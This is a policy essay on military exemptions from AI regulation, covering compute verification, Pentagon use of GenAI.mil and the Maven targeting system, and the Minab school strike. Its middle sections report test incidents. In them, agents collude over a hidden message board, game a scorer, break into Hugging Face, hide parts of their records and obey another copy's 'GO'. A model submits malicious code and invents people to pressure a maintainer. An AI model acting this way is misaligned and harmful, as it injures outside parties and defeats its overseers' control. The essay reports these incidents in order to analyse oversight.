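The building's power use cannot even show that it houses AI, because many data centres draw a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. The chips are more informative. If an inspector counts 10,000 of them, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ if they are busy 40% of the time. This total is the training compute, measured in FLOP, which some rules already use as a threshold, but it does not show whether the model is for military or civilian use.

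She can also find out what kind of work the chips are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds. The experiment used a single chip and a very small model, so it doesn't show how well the method would work across a frontier data centre. Even a perfect detector would not show who ordered the training or why.

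An outsider looking for evidence of military purpose would have to ask for contracts, fine-tuning data, user accounts or the requests themselves. A defence ministry would guard all of these closely, and a company might refuse to hand over its customers' data. Better hardware would not help much. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove facts about how each chip is used. They concede that the processor could hardly establish whether a chip is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

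Location sometimes shows whether an AI system is military. Aarne and Petrie note that intelligence agencies may already know which facilities are military, and a server hall on an air base is easy to identify. But location doesn't help when an army rents space in a commercial data centre.

### Does integration defeat other kinds of inspection too?

An inspector who only wants to measure a training run may still walk past classified servers. If civil-military integration makes inspection dangerous, a boundary based on scale or capability might have the same problem. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a rule covering every medium or large data centre would include some that run a government's classified networks. They would monitor AI chips instead and keep AI data centres away from military sites. In 2024, more than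 80% of the power that data centres consumed went to work other than AI, so inspectors could leave most of them alone.

The objection is weakest against rules on scale. An inspector can establish scale from a chip count and some electrical readings, but would need to see data and users to establish purpose. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, disclosure is still dangerous but close inspection is less necessary. States have managed that combination before, for example in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited when and where inspectors could look at tanks and aircraft.

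Secrecy is a bigger problem for rules on capability, because somebody has to test the model. Outsiders can test a public model without learning its developer's secrets, as Hickey points out, but a military model's results may themselves be secret. A state whose model can find an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers will not want to publish that score. Companies also have secrets to protect. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information.

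Testing AI is also less certain than inspections under older arms control treaties. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could use physical measurements to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent test that can reliably detect harmful AI behaviour in advance.

Inspection has practical limits whatever the inspector is looking for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include surprise visits and dismantling sample chips to catch deliberate deception, are not yet feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking buildings for hidden rooms during construction,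 and warns that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small sites.

A government may also refuse to open its military data centres, and an agreement that accepts this refusal restores the civil-military boundary. Brundage's accounting idea, in Kreps and colleagues, would partly solve this problem. If states know how many advanced chips exist and can account for most of them, they can estimate the maximum computing power that remains hidden without entering any military sites. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when a state withdraws submarine fuel from inspection but still reports the total quantity. The method depends on chip production staying expensive and concentrated in a few places, and it would become harder if China built a separate supply chain.

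## What armed forces use AI for

Inspectors can rarely see what an army does with its chips, so most evidence about military AI comes from auditors, officials, suppliers and journalists. Much of it concerns routine work, which supports the claim that most military AI handles logistics, paperwork and the sorting of data. Supporters of military exemptions can use this claim to argue that the exemptions let little dangerous AI escape regulation, though that holds only if routine work is also safe. Those who want to abolish the exemptions can argue from the same claim that an army's payroll chatbot is no different from a bank's and should follow the same rules.

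### Projects and users

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, counted at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon in early 2022. According to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), the Army had about 232 and the Navy 215. Only 23 of the Army's projects and about 39 of the Navy's had moved from research to purchasing, together about 14% of the two services' projects.

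These figures sort projects by service and stage of funding, so they don't show how many dealt with spare parts and how many with targets. Some clearly concerned combat. C4ISRNET (2022) reported that the list included work on the MQ-9 drone, and that the Pentagon's combat interests were target recognition, battlefield analysis and autonomy for uncrewed vehicles. Counting projects is also a poor measure, since a small experiment and a major weapons programme each count as one.

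The data were incomplete, and GAO's *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* (March 2022) called for a better inventory. The count also predates ChatGPT, so it is almost no help in assessing the use of frontier AI. At 11 federal agencies that GAO examined later, reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. GAO left the Pentagon out of its review of 23 civilian agencies' AI inventories because it had recently reported on the Pentagon.

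The best public evidence on military use of frontier models comes from GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its staff commercial chatbots. The platform first offered Google's Gemini and later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the number at 1.7 million at the start of September. Later that month, an official reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

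Many of these people probably use the platform lightly. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, but CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a May post from his office that reported 1.3 million users and just over 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user in more than five months. Either most users had only just joined or many rarely came back. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) suggests a smaller core of regular users.

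Nearly all the examples officials give are office work. Michael mentioned job descriptions, and an annual report to Congress that staff could draft in five hours instead of 200. Another official told DefenseScoop (2026) that a short-staffed team had used the platform for a report to Congress and called the report their best in five years. Staff have also set up more than 100,000 AI agents for particular jobs. These agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

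A person familiar with OpenAI's military customers told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists largely of routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. The source was describing military work in general, though, and did not cite a sample of what armed forces ask chatbots to do.

GenAI.mil is also not a fair sample of military AI. The Pentagon launched it on unclassified networks and cleared its versions of ChatGPT and Grok only for sensitive information that is unclassified. Armed forces use classified networks to plan air strikes, so even if the Pentagon used AI heavily for targeting, little of that work would appear in the platform's figures. Michael made the same point when he told his audience that "we're not talking about the warfighters in Central Command", the headquarters running the war in Iran.

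### What governments say they use AI for

Governments named a wider range of uses when the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs collected their views for the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI. The first column of the table below lists uses they named, and the other two columns compare each use with civilian work and with the use of force.

| Use that states named | Similar civilian work | Connection to the use of force |
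|---|---|---|
| Logistics, maintenance, procurement, administration | The same work in any large company | Usually indirect |
| Simulation and training | Flight simulators, staff training | Indirect, unless planners rehearse an attack |
| Detecting intrusions into computer networks | Corporate network security | Usually indirect |
| Spotting disinformation and changes in public mood | Content moderation, market research | Usually indirect |
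| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | Analysis of satellite images for farmers or insurers | Can supply targets |
| Support for decisions and command | Dispatch software for ambulances | Can recommend strikes |
| Uncrewed vehicles | Delivery drones | Direct if the vehicle is armed |

The list contains no numbers, so readers cannot tell from it whether any use is more common than another. It also underrepresents weapons, because the General Assembly had asked for a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. States described only one group of uses as "not directly related to combat": logistics, maintenance, procurement, resource allocation, administration, simulation and training. They grouped intelligence work with command instead. The dangers they listed included target selection errors and excessive trust in AI.

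The phrase "routine logistics and analysis" combines two activities that governments themselves keep separate. An analyst's work may be routine, such as counting lorries in a photograph, but the risk depends on who receives the count and what they do with it. The American figures also don't cover China or Russia, whose armed forces may use AI for a different mix of tasks.

### How Maven connects analysis to strikes

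The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon took over as the main contractor. The project produced the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information and recommends actions to a human who decides.

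CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how an operator uses it:

1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target.
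3. The operator selects a target, and Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
4. The operator orders the strike in the same program and then watches the result.

Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS argues that operators can work this fast "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

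There is less evidence that AI makes strikes more precise than that it makes them faster. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. The models may have improved since then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military's early use of AI there began, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, but it counts against the claim that AI makes strikes more precise.

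Image recognition is narrow AI, but Maven gained frontier AI in late 2024, when Palantir connected it to Anthropic's Claude, the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. A former Maven official said language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the agency that ran part of the project credited the models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

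Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Michael said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to hit a target someone else has chosen.

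The first two accounts can both be true if Claude sorts and describes places that other software or people have already found. Michael's account is harder to accept as a description of the whole system, because his colleague Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, had told a Palantir conference in March that users now go from identifying a target to striking it "all from one system".

### The strike on the school in Minab

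The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, one day after Trump's order to phase out Claude. Using Maven, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. By 8 April, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

These averages give some idea of the burden on the people who had to review the targets. They don't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams worked at once and planners had presumably prepared some of the targets in advance. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

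A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile.

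Reporters agree on much of what went wrong in the Minab school strike. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that nobody adequately updated the intelligence record after the site changed. American officials believed the site was still a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to the broadcaster KEYT.

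They agree less about AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame and that the cause was "human error in wartime". Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from the German technology site heise online, concluded that a chatbot like Claude had apparently played no decisive part, and blamed decisions throughout the process, from maintaining the data to carrying out the strike.

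Later reports made the human failures look worse. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for reasons of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development software had displayed alerts about the outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed old intelligence and satellite images, as well as reliance on AI-assisted targeting. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

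Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The head of its British business had earlier said that militaries decide how to use AI targeting tools, according to MyJoyOnline. Both statements could be true whether or not Maven recommended the school, because software that works correctly can still recommend the wrong target if the record it processes is wrong.

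In a Bloomberg interview in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He also said he thought the military had obeyed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) rightly objects that someone who doesn't know how the model was used cannot know whether anyone obeyed the principle. Amnesty International USA accused him of being quick to shift blame to the military.

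Even a human decision may have been a weak check. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". If the report of ignored warnings is right, though, people had the warning in Minab and went ahead anyway, so the problem was not a shortage of information.

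The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation's findings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" in March, and investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was because failures that went back years needed further investigation. By early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings, according to Associated Press (2026), although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed any of the data, or how long a human reviewed the target.

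Disasters like this can happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 passengers, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such cases often begin with a false assumption nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing practice can "speed up that type of error". He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that would prevent civilian harm.

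### Share of uses and share of risk

The expected harm from any group of AI uses depends on how many uses there are, how likely each is to cause harm, and how bad the harm would be. A count of users measures only the first of these.

CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users in June 2026. If those were the only two systems and nobody used both, GenAI.mil would have about 95% of the users, or about 19 times as many as Maven. Maven would still account for more than half the expected harm if its average user posed more than about 19 times the risk of an average GenAI.mil user.

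Nobody has measured that ratio, but for accidents that kill people it is probably well above 19. A bad job description wastes a few hours of someone's time, while Maven's users helped strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. In Minab, whether or not AI played a part, one wrong entry in a targeting process led to the deaths of more than 150 people.

The comparison is less clear for misalignment, which can do damage without a weapon. The 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil may give a model more opportunities to go wrong than Maven does, so office work could hold a large share of the risk because there is so much of it. That would weaken the argument that exempting routine military AI is harmless.

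The data therefore suggest only that most reported use of generative AI on the Pentagon's unclassified platform is office work. They do not show that most military AI projects are routine, that classified use is similar, or that other countries' armed forces use AI as America's do. They also do not show that the risks are small just because the most common uses are office work.

This makes it hard to exempt only the harmless part of military AI. An exemption for "analysis" would cover Maven, at least until an operator orders a strike. An exemption for record-keeping would cover the task that failed first in Minab, where an old entry in an intelligence file still described a school as a naval base.

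## Misalignment and accidents on both sides of the line

In Minab, the armed forces kept the outdated record, used the targeting software and fired the missile, so a rule for military AI could in principle have covered every step. Misalignment can begin much earlier, while a company is training a model that no soldier has yet used. That possibility is the basis of the main argument against the civil-military line:

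1. Training fixes much of a frontier model's hazard.
2. Armed forces and civilians increasingly run the same models.
3. So a rule that depends on the user leaves the hazard in place when the user changes.

A hazard is anything about the model that could lead to harm, such as a tendency to break rules when a task is hard. The harm also depends on where the model runs and what it can access.

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards the attempts that look successful. If the program scores cheating as success, the model becomes more likely to cheat again, a problem known as reward hacking. Every copy of the finished model has the same tendency, including any copy that an air force installs.

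The argument is weaker for accidents. A model that misreads blurred photographs will misread them for both an insurer and an air force. But many accidents start with the user rather than the model's training, as when people fail to update an intelligence file.

### What civilian testers saw in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, and given them cybersecurity problems to solve. The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and organised joint projects to fool the program that scored the test. About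 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the program would check how they had done it.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The company's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

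OpenAI then looked for causes in training. It found from the records of a training run that contributed to the main model involved that complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on. Training had reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the break-in. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during such a run. OpenAI believes this behaviour came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

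This is the most direct evidence that the fault began in training, but it is a correlation. A firmer test would be to train the same model with and without the rewarded cheating and compare the results. The evidence also comes from OpenAI itself. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and saw more than a thousand unedited records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but their investigation did not cover the earlier events in training.

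Later in July, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in Britain's science department. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against hacking off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

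Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Because these numbers are small, AISI ran a larger follow-up experiment.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Each scenario set a legitimate target, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

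| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
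| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models faced the same kind of task with the same safeguards off, so the setting cannot explain why their rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Most of the difference must come from how their developers made them. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but the last column shows that this was mostly because it predicted the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further.

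The experiment's designers acknowledge its limits. AISI did not know how the companies had trained the models, so its evidence about training is indirect. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, so its 32% may not predict what it would do on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models may have behaved better partly because they more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

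Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether better information would stop Mythos 5. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

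A user would normally put such a prohibition in the main instructions, where it might work better. Even so, the result gives buyers reason to doubt that they can correct a model's tendencies by telling it the rules. A ministry could write its rules of engagement into the instructions and still not know whether the model would follow them during a long task.

All this evidence comes from hacking exercises, which are unusual work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder misconduct in a wider range of work. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.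 Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its earlier security incidents.

Those earlier incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. But most of those records showed no sign of internet access, so the search provides little evidence of what the models would have done with it.

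Changing supplier would not avoid the problem. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

### How far armed forces run the same models

The evidence that civilian and military users share AI models is strong in the United States. The Pentagon has put commercial models on both its unclassified and classified networks, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, though perhaps not the version that AISI tested in July.

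*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) described this trend before most of these deployments. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. The paper reported that commercial laboratories were working with armed forces to fine-tune general models on military data. It also identified a hazard other than misalignment, which is that an enemy can study the public version of a model for weaknesses that the military version may share.

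But the military version of a model may differ from the civilian one. Claude Gov is a separate set of models from the commercial Claude, and a contractor may train a model further before a ministry receives it. Extra training could remove a dangerous tendency, leave it unchanged or add a new one. These differences matter because OpenAI traces its incident to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that a developer could change for a government customer more easily than the rest of training. Outsiders cannot tell how different the military versions are, and the evidence is mostly American.

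Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models altogether. A government that did so would have a good case for separate military rules, because its soldiers and civilians would no longer use the same models. But a ministry that used the same training methods could still produce a model with the same faults, and fewer people outside government could notice them. Few governments could afford to train their own frontier model anyway.

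### Why most of the known failures are civilian

A defender of military exemptions can object that all these incidents happened at companies or at a civilian institute, and that if military systems had the same faults, some should have shown up by now. An opponent can reply that military failures are secret. That secrecy makes both positions hard to test, and a lack of reported failures on classified networks is not evidence for either.

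Some military accidents become public, usually because somebody outside the unit is hurt. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. British investigators found that the Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile. In Minab, the victims were schoolchildren, and reporters reconstructed much of what happened.

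Both cases support the view that automated systems cause or contribute to military accidents. Neither is comparable to the break-in at Hugging Face. The Patriot used much older and narrower automation, and the known failures in Minab were human. No model in either case is known to have pursued an aim its operators had not given it.

The civilian incidents suggest why a similar failure on a defence network could stay hidden. Hugging Face, an independent company, could announce that it had been attacked. In Britain, an outsider rejected the malicious code. On a closed military network, the victim might be another office of the same ministry, with no right to speak publicly.

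People with full access to the records can also miss such failures. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 records and overlooked a case from January 2026, which the company found only in August. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had disguised small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. A ministry that believes it has had no such incidents may therefore be wrong, especially if nobody has done a similar search.

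The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by outsiders. A defence ministry could do much the same using investigators with security clearances, and keep the results secret. The ministry and its supplier would then at least learn whether the civilian findings also apply to military systems.

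Secrecy limits what anyone can claim about how often frontier models misbehave in military use. It limits claims about training less, because companies do the training and the evidence about it is therefore civilian. If civilian users find a flaw in a model, a military that uses the same model has reason to check for it.

### The model and what it is connected to

A better objection is that the setting a model runs in matters more than the model itself. The best evidence comes from a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during such exercises. The break-in rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and supporting software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

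The tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and some of those 198 may have no solution. The 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. AISI found that errors in its instructions had led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But other agents misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the problem properly.

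OpenAI also did not monitor these tests with the software it already used to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The effect of a 100-fold reduction in the failure rate depends on how much work the model does and how much damage a failure can cause. Suppose a model breaks out of its assigned task once in every 10 attempts under test conditions, and once in every 1,000 with full protections. An organisation that gave it 100,000 such tasks with full protections would see about 100 failures instead of 10,000. If each of those 100 failures did 100 times as much damage as a failure in the test, the total harm would equal that of 10,000 test failures.

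Military use can raise or lower the risk. A network with no link to the internet protects outsiders from a misbehaving model, but may bring the model closer to weapons and intelligence files. A chatbot that drafts job descriptions has access to very little, but a model that carries out offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon permitted, works under conditions much closer to those of the July tests. It has orders to break into computers, a route to its target and a reason to keep trying. If it goes beyond its target, it might attack a hospital or a neutral country's network, and no civilian test can measure how that would affect escalation.

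The protections may also be weaker on the military side, since Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene as the commercial safeguards sometimes can. The Pentagon may well have other controls. But a military customer has an understandable reason to remove a company's safeguards, since many of them would block work that soldiers can legally do but civilians cannot. AISI similarly turned off the safeguards in its own tests to find out what the models could do.

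In the OpenAI incident, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that nobody had authorised this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took the message as authorisation and ran the code. Other agents refused to take part. Armed forces depend on knowing who may give an order, so a model that accepts one from another copy of itself is a more serious problem for them than for most civilian users.

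The objection therefore succeeds against any plan that regulates training but ignores how people use the model afterwards. It is a weaker argument for military exemptions. If a model's surroundings can change its rate of misconduct 100-fold, somebody needs to check those surroundings, and a military exemption removes the outside check on them.

### Whether armed forces test more strictly

Exemptions would do little harm if armed forces checked their systems at least as carefully as civilian regulators do. They have a long tradition of doing so. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, which calls for eliminating hazards where possible and reducing the risk from the rest, and defines how much risk is acceptable.

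They trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later asked how safe a new technology must be before the public should accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Engineers can design to a threshold like this, and inspectors can reject a system that exceeds it. Governments have not agreed on such a threshold for AI.

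The strongest case for separate military rules is that they would be stricter, because they would draw on decades of experience that AI companies lack in handling aircraft, explosives and reactors. A defence ministry that applied its older standards to a frontier model might well refuse to use it for dangerous work.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations cite an arms race with China to justify rapid military adoption, and so accept risks that older standards would rule out. They also accuse the AI industry of using engineering terms loosely. A "safety case", for example, once meant a structured argument that a particular system was safe enough for a particular job.

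Their paper shows that strict standards exist and gives reasons to expect pressure on them, but showing which side is laxer would require comparing military and civilian tests on the same model. They also treat catastrophic risks from AI as speculation that distracts from ordinary engineering. They wrote that before agents broke into Hugging Face, and the distinction is harder to maintain now because agents that evade controls and tamper with their own records are an engineering problem.

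Armed forces may also have good reasons to accept more risk. Starr distinguished the risk to each individual from the total risk to society, and observed that military organisations give more weight to the second. A commander may use an unreliable system because waiting for a better one would lead to more deaths, whereas a hospital can usually wait. That supports a different safety threshold in war, though someone still has to set it and check that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West add that military standards often influence civilian ones, so a low safety threshold could later spread to power stations and hospitals.

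Their engineering definition of safety raises a harder problem for the argument about training. They define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a dangerous way, which engineers can judge only for a specified use, so a general test of Mythos 5 cannot establish whether a targeting system built on it is safe. They also reject comparisons with average human performance, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

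This view is right about approval but too narrow about warning signs. A team testing a targeting system would concentrate on targeting, and might never give the model the kind of impossible problem that led agents to attack outsiders. A general test can reveal that tendency early, and the ministry's engineers can then check whether it could do damage in their system.

Current exemptions do not require the ministry to do its half of this work. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts exclusively military systems regardless of how well an army tests them. It would be easier to defend an exemption that excused a ministry from civilian procedures only if it published an equally strict standard and let inspectors with security clearance confirm its compliance. The aviation convention's duty of due regard for civil aircraft is a mild version of this idea.

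### Where the argument is weakest

The weakest premise is that training determines much of a model's hazard. AISI kept the setting the same, changed the model and saw attack rates between 0% and 60%. OpenAI changed the model's instructions and software and saw a reduction of more than 100-fold. Both training and setting clearly matter, but these results come from different models and tests, so nobody can use them to work out how much each contributes. Measuring that would take an experiment with several models in several settings, including a realistic military one.

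The premise about shared models has better support, at least in the United States, but it will continue to hold only if armed forces keep buying commercial models. The conclusion also needs qualifying, because a rule for civilian developers can protect soldiers if it makes a company find and correct a fault before selling the model to anyone. Such a rule leaves a gap when a developer trains a model only for a ministry, someone changes the model after delivery, or the rule covers only how people use the model.

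Even a modest version of the training premise counts against drawing the line by user. Some dangerous tendencies come with the model, and the user may be unable to see or remove them. The developer needs to hear about failures wherever they happen, because only the developer can retrain the model. Getting this information to the right people is difficult even within one company. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Secrecy rules would be a further obstacle for a warning from a classified network.

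## Help with biological weapons

Unlike misalignment, which begins with the developer, help with biological weapons begins with a user who wants to cause harm. That user could be a civilian with an ordinary chatbot subscription, and the resulting weapon could be deadlier than most that armies own. Rules that separate civilian products from weapons handle this case badly. According to *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), the talks on the Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI, while the military forums dealt only with AI developed in the military domain.

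### What an uplift study compares

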